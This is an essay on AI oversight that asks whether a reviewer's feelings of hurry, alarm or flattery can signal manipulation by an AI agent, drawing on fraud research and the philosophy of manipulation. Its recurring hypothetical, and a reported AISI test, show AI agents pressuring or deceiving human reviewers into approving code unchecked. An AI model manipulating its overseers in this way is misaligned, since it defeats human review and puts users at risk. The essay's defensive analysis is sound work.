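# Emotional reactions as a sign of manipulation when people oversee AI

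## What does it mean to treat a feeling as evidence of manipulation?

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, reviews, approves, corrects or can stop what an AI system does. The overseer often has to rely on the system's own reports of its activity, which can sway as well as inform. If a message from the system makes the overseer feel hurried, flattered or alarmed, that feeling may be a sound response to the facts, but it may also be a sign that the system is manipulating them. Anti-fraud campaigns give the public roughly the same warning about phone calls from strangers.

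Suppose an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, has rewritten part of the login code for a payment service. A human reviewer must approve the change before it goes live. The agent asks the reviewer to approve it at once, warning that attackers are about to get in and that customers will lose their savings if the reviewer waits. It adds that most engineers would miss how serious this is, and that it came to this reviewer because of their judgment.

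The reviewer normally follows a routine. GitHub, which hosts software projects, advises people reviewing agents' changes to start with the list of files and the size of the change, then look for anything that weakens the automated tests before reading any of the application's code. These first steps take a few minutes. The agent's message gives the reviewer a reason to skip them, even though the reviewer may be the last barrier before the change reaches customers. If an agent can talk its overseer round, it is effectively unsupervised. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented online identities and tried, without success, to get a person to approve malicious code.

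### Verdict, evidence or trigger

By now the reviewer's heart is beating a little faster, and they may feel a little proud too. Suppose they have learned to treat such feelings as a sign of manipulation. What they should do now depends on how they interpret that rule, and there are at least three interpretations.

People overseeing an AI agent might treat a feeling as a verdict, concluding that any message that causes it is manipulative and rejecting the message. They might treat it as evidence that makes manipulation slightly or much more likely, and weigh it with everything else they know. Or they might treat it as a trigger to stop and check before doing anything else, however honest they think the agent is.

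These three readings can lead to different decisions when the agent is telling the truth. Suppose attackers really have found a hole in the login code. A reviewer who treats the feeling as a verdict turns down a fix the company badly needs. One who treats it as evidence may still approve the fix if the server's records show the attack under way. One who treats it as a trigger loses a few minutes, which might matter here but usually wouldn't. The dispute over whether the rule is any good depends on which reading people have in mind, and the advice behind the rule seldom distinguishes between them.

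### Where the rule comes from

Most of that advice is about fraud. The clearest example comes from the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, which treats pressure in three ways within a few lines. In its list of things only scammers say, the FTC (2024) puts "Act now!" first and calls it a scam, which is a verdict. It then writes that "pressuring you to act now is always a sign of a scam", which treats the pressure as conclusive evidence. It also says the pressure is a reason to stop. On another page, the FTC gives only the verdict that anyone who pressures a person to pay or hand over personal information is a scammer, since honest businesses allow time to decide.

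The FTC describes what the caller does rather than the feeling it produces. Other campaigns include the feeling itself. Education Authority Northern Ireland's *How To Spot A Scam* lists signs that scams often show, among them urgency and a message that makes the reader panicked, fearful, hopeful or curious. This treats the feeling as evidence of a scam, and "often" is a sensible qualification. Stop! Think Fraud, a UK government campaign, likewise names false urgency and emotion among fraudsters' tactics.

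AARP, an American organisation for older people, wanted advice on scams that was as easy to remember as "stop, drop and roll", the drill American children learn in case their clothes catch fire. Its *Steel Yourself Against Scams* recommends an "active pause" when unexpected contact comes with a surge of emotion and a sense of urgency. *Tricks Fraudesters Use to Fool the Elderly* (DeLiema, 2017) explains that fraudsters try to bring a target into "the ether", a state of high emotional arousal that can be excitement at a promised fortune as well as fear or anger at a threat. It recommends a similar defence, which is to notice the emotion, wait, and talk the matter over with a friend.

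The idea also comes from media literacy, the teaching of how to judge what one reads. In *Building a Fact-Checking Habit by Checking Your Emotions*, Caulfield tells readers to stop and spend thirty seconds checking a claim when happiness, anger, pride or vindication pushes them to share it. His example is a tweet about the Nazis' murder of a US senator's relatives, which Twitter users had shared more than 55,000 times. He asks whether the people sharing it know that it is true, but doesn't call it false. He later made this habit part of the first step of SIFT, his four-step method. *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym* lists the steps as stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims back to their original context.

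Caulfield's reason for the habit is mostly about the reader. He argues that people already check what they know to be important and analyse whatever puts them in an analytical mood, but have a poor record with things that make them angry or overjoyed. He does think that skilled activists exploit this, but the advice would hold even if nobody did, because people whose judgment is shaky should slow down whether or not someone made it so on purpose. This gives the trigger version a justification that the others lack.

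Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, recommends SIFT, including its emotional check, for information that people increasingly gather with such models. But *The SIFT method* (Willison, 2025) addresses readers, who have nothing to approve. Walsh, writing for MIT's Sloan School of Management, describes people closer to the overseer's position, consultants who tried to validate a language model's answers and met with escalating persuasion. Walsh recommends training employees to recognise an AI system's persuasion tactics and to validate its outputs outside the chat. OWASP, a body that catalogues software risks, lists human-agent trust exploitation, which Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes as attackers using deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations to obtain unsafe approvals from people. For the same risk, SecureFlag, a security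 training company, advises designers to keep emotional language out of safety-critical steps and to train users on patterns of manipulation.

All of these recommendations concern tactics and wording. The claim that an overseer's own alarm or pride should count as evidence goes further, and for now only analogy supports it. The analogy is imperfect because a person who hangs up on a stranger loses almost nothing, whereas a reviewer's job is to deal with the agent's requests, and some honest requests are urgent. One part of AARP's trigger also doesn't apply, since a reviewer expects contact from the agent.

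### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Treating a feeling as evidence of manipulation requires a clear idea of what manipulation is. Rational persuasion, roughly, influences a person by giving them reasons and evidence they can examine, while manipulation bypasses or impairs their reasoning, often with its aim hidden. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to AI systems. An output counts as rational persuasion if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It counts as manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. An agent that attaches the server records and points to the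 suspicious entries is using rational persuasion, while one that only repeats that customers will be ruined is manipulating, or close to it.

Most real messages do some of both. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. Their catalogue of persuasive features doesn't separate the two cleanly either. It lists fearmongering and threats as manipulative strategies, but it puts praise and flattery under building trust and rapport, which can serve honest argument as well as manipulation.

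They also distinguish the harm that manipulation does to a person's reasoning from the harm that may come from the resulting decision. This distinction matters to the reviewer because code can be good or bad whether the message accompanying it is a manipulative plea or a calm, well-reasoned argument. Even if the reviewer's alarm did prove that the agent was manipulating them, it would not prove that the login change was unsafe, only that the message was a poor reason to think it safe.

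In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle includes emotion in his definition of manipulation. He describes belief, desire and emotion as three psychological "levers" that a manipulator can work on, each with its own standards. A belief should be true, and the person should attend to it when it is relevant. A desire should follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do. An emotion should be appropriate to the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. On this account, lying is one kind of manipulation, but a person can also manipulate without saying anything false, as Iago does when he works on Othello's jealousy.

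This view fits the agent's warning of disaster fairly well, and perhaps its praise. It fits the demand for immediate approval less well, because pressure alone need not put the reviewer in a faulty mental state. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises this difficulty about nagging and peer pressure and describes Noggle's 2025 reply, the "Mistake Account." On that account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and giving in against one's better judgment is also a mistake. A reviewer who knows they ought to read the code but approves it to make the pressure stop has made this kind of mistake. It remains disputed whether all manipulative pressure works this way.

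These ideas may not apply to software, because Noggle's 1996 definition depends on intention and an AI agent may not have intentions of the required sort. Under that definition, an influencer manipulates by trying to move someone away from what the influencer thinks is true, relevant or appropriate. Someone who sincerely overrates a danger and frightens others about it is therefore mistaken but not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses. One can drop the requirement of intention, keep it and deny that such systems manipulate, say that they manipulate in a looser sense, or look for manipulation in a lack of concern with how the influence operates. El-Sayed and colleagues in effect drop the requirement, since they define manipulative outputs by their likely effects on people. That is convenient for overseers, who need to know whether a message is degrading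 their judgment but don't have to settle whether the agent has intentions.

Treating a feeling as evidence of manipulation can only catch influence that produces a feeling. El-Sayed and colleagues use a distinction from the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who separates influence that bypasses reason, by working outside a person's awareness, from influence that counters reason, by stirring up emotions or desires the person is conscious of. An overseer can notice the second kind but not the first. Selective figures or a well-chosen default option could steer an overseer without producing any feeling, so feeling calm doesn't prove that an overseer isn't being manipulated.

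### Feelings that fit the facts

If attackers are about to break into a payment service, the person responsible for it should be worried. Fear of a real danger fits the facts, and an agent that causes it by describing the danger accurately has done nothing wrong. Noggle gives the example of a speaker who vividly describes starving children in Rwanda so that the listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper moral weight. He argues that this emotional appeal is not manipulative, because the speaker is trying to move the listener towards the appropriate response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar observation about graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking. El-Sayed and colleagues also hold that good deliberation includes relevant emotional information.

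An emotion can fail to fit a situation in several ways. It may rest on a false belief, as when someone fears attackers who don't exist. It may be the wrong emotion or too strong, as when Noggle's character Paul tries to make Peter angry with a friend for cancelling a picnic, which called only for mild regret. Or it may give a true fact more weight than the decision warrants. In another of Noggle's examples, Jill is anxious about possible lay-offs at work, and Jack reminds her of them while they discuss whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping the anxiety will make her easier to bully. An AI agent could do the same by bringing up last year's data breach while asking for approval of an unrelated change.

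So a feeling out of proportion to what the overseer has verified is a better sign of manipulation than a strong feeling alone. In the login case, the reviewer has a claim about attackers, a claim about customers' savings and a compliment, and has verified almost none of it. Great alarm on so little evidence is suspicious in a way it would not be if the reviewer were looking at the server records.

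But this refinement is hard to apply, because an overseer often cannot judge whether a feeling is proportionate before checking the facts. A reviewer who is told of an attack on the login system cannot know how much fear it deserves without knowing whether the attack is real. The first report of any real emergency also arrives before its recipient has verified it, so for the first few minutes an honest agent with terrible news will look much like a manipulative agent with invented news.

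Noggle's own account makes the difficulty worse. In one of his examples, Smith makes Jones very angry. To say that Smith manipulated Jones, one would need to know how angry Smith thinks it reasonable for Jones to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle concludes that people can seldom be sure whether a stranger is acting manipulatively. An AI agent is, if anything, harder to judge, because it is less familiar than a human stranger.

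The emotion also interferes with the assessment. Noggle relies on the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's view that emotions determine which information a creature takes into account and which options it considers. A frightened reviewer will tend to think about the attackers and will feel that the fear is about right. The FTC similarly warns that people have to get past their panic before they can hear the clues that a caller is lying.

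The proportion test is still partly useful despite this objection. The reviewer cannot yet compare the alarm with the facts, but can compare it with the support the message offers, so they can see without investigating that a message contains a deadline and a catastrophe but no records. This comparison cannot distinguish a hasty but honest warning from a dishonest one. To do that, the reviewer has to look beyond the message, and here the evidence version of the rule begins to depend on the trigger version.

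### How good is the signal?

How useful a feeling is as evidence of manipulation depends partly on how often it occurs when there is manipulation and how often it occurs when there isn't. The same is true of a family dog's barking as a sign of burglars. Suppose the dog barks at 80 of every 100 burglars who come to the door, which is its hit rate, and at 40 of every 100 honest callers, which is its false alarm rate. Dividing the hit rate by the false alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a bark favours "burglar" over "honest caller". For this dog it is 80/40, or 2. A ratio of 1 would make the barking worthless as a sign. How worried the family should be after a bark also depends on what share of their callers are burglars.

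For an overseer, the warning sign is a feeling of hurry, pride or alarm. Its hit rate is the share of manipulative messages that produce the feeling, and its false alarm rate is the share of honest messages that also produce it.

The family could try to improve their guard dog by making it jumpier, so that it barks at 95 burglars in 100 but also at 70 honest callers in 100. It would catch more burglars, but each bark would be weaker evidence of one, because the likelihood ratio would drop to about 1.4. This mainly changes the dog's response bias, its general tendency to bark or keep quiet whoever is at the door. The family could instead train the dog to recognise burglars, so that it still barks at 80 in 100 of them but at only 10 honest callers in 100, which gives a ratio of 8. This improves the dog's discernment, its ability to tell burglars from honest callers. Overseers who learn to distrust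 every emotional message may only have become jumpier. They will reject more manipulation but also more honest warnings, and anyone who counts only the manipulation they catch will think the training worked.

The verdict version needs a false alarm rate close to zero, or at least an overseer who can ignore honest warnings without much harm. The evidence version needs only a likelihood ratio above 1, though a ratio barely above 1 is weak evidence. The trigger version could be justified even at a ratio of exactly 1, provided that strong feeling makes people worse at judging and that checking takes little effort.

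The false alarm rate also depends on how honest parties communicate. DeLiema points out that fraudsters' tactics are not unique to fraud, and that people meet them every day in ordinary shops and charity appeals. Where honest parties use these tactics, alarm and excitement are weak evidence of dishonesty. Following SecureFlag's advice to keep emotional language out of safety-critical steps would lower the false alarm rate. If honest agents reported even emergencies in unemotional language, fewer of their messages would set off the feeling, and a message that did would be stronger evidence of manipulation, at least until manipulative agents learned to write the same way.

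## What does strong emotion do to the judgment of people targeted by fraud?

A reviewer who has just read that customers are about to lose their savings may be in no state to weigh a likelihood ratio. The closest evidence comes from fraud, where criminals try to produce such states on purpose. It suggests two ways emotion could make the rule fail. A frightened or excited person might not notice that something is wrong, or might notice and go ahead anyway. In the second case, teaching people to notice would do little good.

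### How strong feelings narrow attention

Much of this work draws on a theory that is only incidentally about fraud. In *Out of Control*, the behavioural economist George Loewenstein (1996) tried to explain why people knowingly act against their own interests. He attributed this to "visceral factors", which include hunger, pain, drug craving, moods and emotions. A visceral factor feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and changes how much a person wants particular things. Fear, for example, makes escape more attractive.

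Loewenstein argues that as such a feeling grows, attention narrows to whatever would satisfy or relieve it, and other goods lose their value. Attention also narrows to the present, but only for goods related to the feeling, so a hungry person becomes more impatient for food but not for money. Finally, it narrows to the self, which is why interrogators can use hunger and lack of sleep to make people betray their friends. In the login case, approving the change is the quickest way for the reviewer to stop feeling alarmed. The narrowing to the self is also a problem because the reviewer's job is to protect customers, and it draws the reviewer towards ending their own discomfort instead.

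Loewenstein thinks that mild feelings can lead to sensible decisions. Someone who is slightly sleepy may leave work early, and someone who is mildly afraid may take precautions. As feelings intensify, they impair judgment more, until at the extreme people stop deciding at all, as when drivers fall asleep at the wheel.

He also states the idea formally, using v for the value that a person's behaviour implies they place on an option and vᵈ for the value they would think they should place on it. Both depend on the option x, the strength a of the feeling that comes with it, and the delay t before it arrives. Suppose a person can have either of two options now and judges them equally good, so that vᵈ(x\*, a\*, 0) = vᵈ(x, a, 0), but the first comes with a stronger feeling, so that a\* > a. Loewenstein's first proposition is that the person will act as though the first option were better: v(x\*,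 a\*, 0) > v(x, a, 0). His second is that this gap between v and vᵈ almost disappears when the feeling lies in the future (t > 0). He calls these propositions to stress that they are tentative.

Together they imply that people make plans in one state and carry them out in another. Loewenstein cites a study in which most of a group of pregnant women said they wanted to give birth without anaesthesia, but most changed their minds once labour began, even women who had given birth before. Whether the mistake was the plan or the change of mind, the women had predicted their own choices badly. Loewenstein also proposes that people generally underestimate how much visceral factors will affect their future behaviour. An overseer who calmly resolves during a training course to treat alarm as a warning may well overestimate how easy that will be when the alarm comes.

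The theory also explains why con men and high-pressure salespeople insist on immediate action. Loewenstein guesses that they know strong feelings tend to subside. A deadline therefore leaves less time for checking and brings the decision forward to when the feeling is strongest.

Langenderfer and Shimp (2001), in *Consumer vulnerability to scams, swindles, and fraud*, applied the theory to scams. *The psychology of scams* (2009), prepared by University of Exeter psychologists for the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator, summarises their argument. A scam message arouses a strong desire or fear, so the target concentrates on the prize or the threat and becomes less motivated to think the message through. They rely on simple rules of thumb and miss the clues that would distinguish the scam from a legitimate offer. Langenderfer and Shimp based this on a survey of expert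 opinion and presented it as a tentative theory for others to test.

Wang and colleagues (2012) studied a phishing email, a message designed to trick people into giving away information such as passwords. They found that people who focused on the email's emotional triggers put less effort into processing it, paid less attention to signs of deception and were more likely to respond.

Langenderfer and Shimp suggest that emotion hides the warning signs of fraud. If so, an excited person should find a dishonest offer more believable than a calm person does. But on Loewenstein's account, emotion makes people act against what they know, so an excited person could want the offer more without finding it more believable.

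### Misleading advertisements after a rigged game

*Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that measured both wanting and believing. The 231 people who completed it were aged either 30 to 40 or 65 to 85. Each played a computer game in which they could win money, or avoid losing it, by quickly pressing a key while a star was on the screen.

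The researchers rigged three versions of the game and randomly assigned each person to one. To cause excitement, they made players lose a relatively large sum, such as $5, and then gradually win money to the sound of clapping or a cash register. To cause anger, they let players win a large sum and then gradually lose money to booing or a buzzer. In the low-arousal version, players won or lost little money and heard no sounds. After each of eight rounds, players looked for 30 seconds at an advertisement that the Federal Trade Commission had designated as misleading, such as one that exaggerated how much fuel a car product would save. They then rated on seven-point scales how much they believed a specific claim in the advertisement and how likely they were to buy the product.

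Only 52 to 59 percent of people in the excitement and anger groups, depending on age and group, reacted to the game by at least the half point that the researchers required. The main analysis covers these "responders" and the people in the low-arousal group who stayed calm, 139 people in all (71 older and 68 younger).

Among them, excitement raised the stated intention to buy by 0.49 points and anger by 0.50, compared with low arousal, and both increases were statistically significant. Belief in the advertisements' claims rose by only 0.07 points with excitement and 0.23 with anger, and neither increase was significant. At face value this favours Loewenstein's account, since people wanted the products more without finding the claims more credible. Kircanski and colleagues conclude that arousal didn't work through credibility, and say they don't know how it did.

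The experiment did not find an effect on belief, but it was too small to rule one out, so the contrast between wanting and believing is uncertain. The standard errors for the belief results are 0.20 and 0.22, so the data are compatible with anger having raised belief by as much as 0.66 points, which is more than the estimated rise in intention to buy.

Half a point is also a modest shift. In the statistical model, an older person of average education and vocabulary in the low-arousal group scored about 2.9 for intention to buy. Arousal would raise that to about 3.4, still on the "unlikely" side of the midpoint. Participants didn't buy anything, and the question asked them to suppose that cost was not a consideration, which removes most of the harm of a bad purchase.

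Excluding people who didn't respond to the game creates a further problem. Random assignment makes groups comparable, but selecting people by their reaction can undo that. People who get excited over a rigged game might also tend to like the look of things in advertisements. Kircanski and colleagues found no significant differences between responders and non-responders on the measures taken beforehand. The effect was weaker when they included everyone, which they interpret as a sign that arousal was responsible. That interpretation is reasonable, but the effect would also be weaker if the selection had produced part of it.

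The experiment is limited evidence about an alarmed reviewer for two reasons. First, the angry players were angry about a game, whereas a fraudster or an AI agent arouses a feeling about the decision itself. That could make the effect stronger, because the feeling pushes the person toward what is requested, or weaker, because the person can see where the feeling comes from. Second, the researchers didn't try to cause fear, and they never asked players which emotions they felt. They cite earlier work by Lerner and colleagues in which anger made people more optimistic about risks and fear made them less optimistic. A frightened reviewer might therefore become more cautious than an angry one. But caution would help only if the reviewer could tell which choice was safer, and the agent's message presents approval as safe and delay as risky.

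### Did it affect younger people?

Most overseers are of working age, so the group aged 30 to 40 is the more relevant one, but early accounts of the experiment suggested that this group was immune. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues' *Heightened Emotional States Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older Adults*, an earlier research brief, reported that excitement and anger raised intention to buy in older adults but not in younger ones. The FINRA Foundation, which helped fund the study, presented the result as one about older people in its 2016 news release, *Emotions Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older Adults*. Ian Gotlib, one of the researchers, suggested in Stanford News' *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions* that older adults may be more susceptible than younger ones when aroused. The later paper names both age groups in its title.

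The two accounts differ mainly in what the researchers tested. For the brief, they analyzed each age group separately, using only the first four rounds, when emotions were strongest. The effect was significant in the older group but not in the younger. For the paper, they used all eight rounds and tested whether the effects in the two groups differed. In older adults, excitement raised intention to buy by 0.55 points and anger by 0.63. The estimates for younger adults, calculated by adding the model's terms, are 0.43 and 0.35. The differences between the age groups were far from significant. The Stanford Center on Longevity, which published the brief, had already noted on its website that younger adults showed a similar but smaller pattern and that the groups did not differ significantly.

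So there is no good evidence on whether younger people are immune or just as susceptible. With only 20 to 26 people in each combination of age and emotion, the experiment could have missed a large difference. The best guess is that the effect is small and in the same direction for someone of a typical overseer's age, but this study alone can't establish that. Research on real victims doesn't show that fraud is mainly a problem of old age either. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review by Shang, Wu and colleagues (2022), found no evidence that older people were more common than others among the victims of online fraud.

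### Hurry

Because Kircanski and colleagues showed people only misleading advertisements, they can't rule out that excited players were keener to buy anything, including honest products. That would be a change in response bias, not in discernment. An experiment on time pressure comes closer to separating the two. Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, asked 170 people in China to judge 16 online scenarios, half of them honest and half fraudulent. Half the participants could take as long as they liked. The others had a time limit for each scenario and a warning that running over could affect their payment. Each limit was the unhurried group's average time, rounded up (40 seconds for an average of 36, for example), so the pressure was fairly mild.

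Lyu and colleagues measured discernment with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"). It is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, after both are converted into positions on a normal curve. A score of zero means a person cannot tell fraud from honesty. The unhurried group scored 2.49 and the hurried group 1.70.

These scores appear to be sums of the scores for two kinds of fraud, because the averages reported for the two kinds, 0.88 and 1.22, add up to the average of the overall scores. If so, one can halve them and convert them back into rates. A person with no lean towards trust or suspicion would catch about 73 percent of frauds when unhurried and wrongly reject about 27 percent of honest messages. Under time pressure, that person would catch about 66 percent of frauds and wrongly reject about 34 percent of honest messages. The likelihood ratio of their judgment that a message is a fraud would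 fall from about 2.7 to about 2.

Time pressure made people significantly worse at judging fraud scenarios about avoiding a loss, such as a threat to an account, but had no significant effect on scenarios about making a gain. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an unexpected windfall is itself a clue people can spot even in a rush, whereas a threatened loss contains no such clue and takes longer to think through. The agent's message in the login case combines a threatened loss with a deadline, as did the scenarios in which people's judgment got worse.

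The experiment has weaknesses. The time limit came from the researchers rather than the messages, participants had no money of their own to lose, and the paper describes its rating scale in two contradictory ways. But Lyu and colleagues cite other experiments that support the result. In some, time limits in fraudulent messages made students more likely to respond, and in another, people under time pressure were more willing to transfer money.

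### Suspecting a scam and going ahead

The psychologists working for the Office of Fair Trading interviewed 25 people who had lost money to scams. Some of their accounts fit the theory of visceral influence. One victim, who had been told by the scammers to be quick, said, "If I'd taken time, I would've thought myself out of it". Others had doubted the offers at the time. One man sent £12 to claim a prize of about £5,800 "even though I know this is not going to happen". Another, who had already paid once and was deciding whether to pay again, wanted the offer to be real but knew it might be false.

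Many victims had kept their decision secret. One woman didn't tell her husband because he would have called her a fool and she didn't want him to interfere. The researchers suspected that these victims half knew what their families would say, and were hiding the decision from their own better judgment as well. They compared this to "multiple self" models in economics, in which a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer compete for control of one person. Loewenstein set out to explain a similar conflict.

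However, some of these victims may have been thinking quite calmly. The researchers found that several saw the payment as a long-odds gamble. A £12 stake on a £5,800 prize is a fair bet if the chance of winning is about 1 in 480, so a person could be 99 percent sure that the offer was a scam and still think it worth trying. Their mistake would be to think that a scam ever pays out, or that the scammers would stop at £12. Similarly, the University of Plymouth's *Mass marketing scams* describes a study in which people's intention to answer a fake prize letter depended on the benefits and risks they perceived, and they were less willing to answer if it asked for an activation fee.

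An overseer could reason in the same way. A reviewer might think the agent's warning is very probably false and still approve the change, because the change looks small and the threatened disaster is enormous. The reviewer's suspicion would be correct but would not stop the approval, even if nothing had clouded their judgment. They would have underestimated the risk of approving, since a small change to login code can do great damage.

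Based on its interviews, the Office of Fair Trading suggests telling the public that if they think an offer might be a scam, it almost certainly is, because their gut instinct is almost always right. The interviews cannot support this, because nearly everyone in them had met a real scam. They show that people sometimes suspect a scam when they meet one, but not how often people suspect honest offers. In hindsight, someone who has lost money may also remember a passing doubt as firmer than it was.

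Other findings in the same research suggest that emotion doesn't simply stop people from thinking. Victims reported putting more effort into analysing scam messages than non-victims did, although this may only be because non-victims throw such messages away unread. Victims also often knew more than average about the subject of the scam, such as investments or prize draws, and the researchers think that this made them overconfident. A reviewer's expertise may therefore not protect them from manipulation.

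Not every fraud victim feels strong emotion, or at least remembers feeling it. In an earlier survey for the Office of Fair Trading, 32 percent of people who had fallen for scams said it was because the marketing looked legitimate and professional, and 30 percent said the scam had caught them off guard. Only 13 percent said it was because they were excited about a prize or a good deal. People sometimes misjudge why they did something, but if the figures are even roughly right, many frauds succeed without the target feeling much emotion that they could notice.

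Surveys of real losses do find some link with emotion. Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues (2022), in *A Moment's Notice*, surveyed 3,280 Americans for AARP, including 1,085 who had lost money to a scam. The victims reported stronger emotional arousal and more stressful life events, on average 4.0 compared with 1.9. Unlike the experiments, this survey covers real losses, but it cannot show whether the emotion came before the loss, because victims may remember the call as upsetting after losing their savings.

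### Acting on the signal

Emotion affects the three versions of the rule differently. The evidence version is the hardest for an overseer to apply, because it requires weighing the feeling while alarmed or hurried, and the experiment by Lyu and colleagues suggests that even mild hurry makes such judgments worse. The verdict version is simpler to apply, but the victims who suspected a scam and paid anyway had already more or less reached the verdict.

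The trigger version needs the least thought, because the overseer only has to stop. But according to Loewenstein, a strong feeling makes stopping unattractive. Kircanski and colleagues therefore advise people to commit, before a sales conversation, to leaving the decision until the next day. This fits Loewenstein's second proposition, since people give a feeling roughly the right weight while it is still in the future. However, Kircanski and colleagues did not test in their experiment whether waiting helps, and their advice assumes that people can wait a day.

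Their results also support Caulfield's reason for pausing, which applies whether or not anyone caused the feeling on purpose. The players' excitement and anger came from a rigged game and had nothing to do with the advertisements, yet their intention to buy rose. An overseer who is on edge because of a bad night or an argument at home has the same reason to wait before approving anything.

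## Can people use their own reactions to detect deception?

Unlike pausing, treating a feeling as evidence makes sense only if dishonest messages produce it more often than honest ones do. Some psychologists think the body reacts differently to deception, and that people who are good at sensing their own bodily reactions are harder to fool.

### Heartbeats, pleas and phishing emails

The most encouraging study concerns interoception, the perception of signals from inside the body, such as the heartbeat. *Interoceptive Accuracy Enhances Deception Detection in Older Adults* (Heemskerk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested adults aged 18 to 34 and 53 to 82. A conference abstract that appears to describe the same people, *Interoceptive Accuracy Enhances Deception Detection With Greater Age* (Ebner, Heemskerk and Lin, 2023), lists 76 younger and 74 older adults.

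The British Psychological Society's *Reading bodily cues may protect against deception in old age* (2024) describes how participants silently counted their heartbeats over seven periods of about 13 seconds, without taking their pulse, while a finger monitor recorded the true number. They then watched 16 news clips of people pleading for the return of a missing relative. Half of these people were lying, and courts later convicted them of kidnapping or murder. Finally, participants judged 40 emails: real phishing attempts, phishing emails the researchers had made up, real emails from banks and companies, and simulated safe ones.

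Ebner and her co-authors found that older adults who counted their heartbeats more accurately were better at spotting both liars and phishing emails, and that this link grew stronger with age within the older group. They found no such link among younger adults, so the result applies at best to older overseers.

The University of Florida (2024), where several of the researchers work, says that older adults who were better at detecting their heartbeat were 15% to 20% better at detecting lies and fake emails. This could mean a proportional improvement or an improvement in percentage points. If older adults with poor heartbeat perception were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, those with better perception would be right 57.5% to 60% of the time on the first reading and 65% to 70% on the second. For someone with no lean towards trust or suspicion, being right 60% of the time gives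 a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and being right 70% of the time gives about 2.3. Either would be useful but weak evidence.

These ratios also describe people's final judgments, which may depend little on their feelings. A correlation cannot show that participants used bodily signals while reading the emails. Declining attention, for example, could make an older person worse at both counting heartbeats and noticing a suspicious web address. Heemskerk and colleagues suggest that the link is missing in younger adults because they rely on reasoning instead of bodily signals, but a common cause that matters mainly in old age would also explain its absence. The result supports calling interoceptive accuracy a "potential protective factor", as they do, but nothing stronger.

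*A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training* gives the same idea weaker support. In this experiment, one group of older adults learned valid verbal cues to lying and another learned valid facial cues. The facial-cue group became worse at detecting lies, while a group that received no training improved. The researchers suggest that older adults may do best by following their "gut instincts", but the untrained group may just have benefited from practice.

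### Does heartbeat counting measure perception?

A person can score well on a heartbeat-counting test without feeling any heartbeats. Researchers usually score each counting period as 1 − |actual − reported| / actual and average the results. If someone's heart beats 15 times in 13 seconds, and they answer "13" because they counted seconds instead of heartbeats, they score 1 − 2/15, or about 0.87 out of 1.

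There is good evidence that people asked to count their heartbeats partly estimate the number. Zamariola et al. (2018) cite a 1999 study in which experimenters set patients' pacemakers to 50, 75 or 110 beats a minute, but the number of heartbeats the patients reported did not change. In *Contribution of Time Estimation and Knowledge to Heartbeat Counting Task Performance*, Desmedt, Corneille and colleagues analysed data from 120 students who had done the task under two sets of instructions. Under the original instructions, the students reported about 47 beats a minute when the true figure was about 78. When told to count only beats they really felt, they reported about 22 when the true figure was 75. So more than half of the beats in the first count were probably guesses. Students who counted seconds faster in a separate task also reported more heartbeats under the original instructions (a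 correlation of 0.41), but this relationship nearly vanished under the stricter ones.

The psychologist Jennifer Murphy used heartbeat counting in much of her early work and now regrets relying on it alone. Murphy (2023), in *Interoception*, argues that a high score cannot distinguish people who feel their heartbeat from people who guess well. She adds that more intelligent people have more accurate beliefs about typical heart rates, which can produce false associations between heartbeat counting and other abilities. This could also explain the phishing result, since someone who knows roughly how fast a heart beats may also know what a bank's emails look like.

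Schulz and colleagues (2021) defend the task, reporting a correlation of 0.42 between heartbeat counting and a different test, in which people judge whether a series of tones is in time with their heart. Desmedt, Luminet and colleagues (2023), in *The Validity Issues of the Heartbeat Counting Task Are Not Ruled Out*, reply that this result came from only 49 people and that a meta-analysis of 22 studies found a correlation of 0.21. Squaring 0.21 shows that the two tests share about 4 percent of their variation, which is very little for two measures of supposedly the same ability. Defenders also note that people tend to get similar scores when they repeat the counting task. Murphy answers that people's beliefs about their heart rate are stable too.

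I find the critics more convincing. If they are right, the correlation with deception detection still holds, but we don't know what the better detectors were good at.

Most people also seem unable to feel their heartbeat at rest. Adams, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments*, pooled data from 381 people who turned a dial until a series of tones seemed to match their heartbeat. Only 55 (14 percent) were consistent enough to count as perceiving it. Most overseers sitting calmly at a desk would probably fail the same test. But they might still notice their heart pounding when alarmed, because the heart contracts more strongly when the body is activated, which should make the beat easier to feel.

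### How observers' bodies respond to liars

Perceiving your heartbeat accurately can help you detect deception only if your body reacts differently to lies than to the truth. In 2019 the psychologists ten Brinke, Lee and Carney reported five experiments suggesting that it does. In two experiments, with 48 and 169 participants, people showed more physiological arousal, and their blood vessels narrowed more, when they watched real criminals lie than when they watched people tell the truth. Videos of people lying about mock crimes had no such effect. In a third experiment, with 71 participants, people showed more arousal when they watched game show contestants who lied about whether they would cooperate over a large prize.

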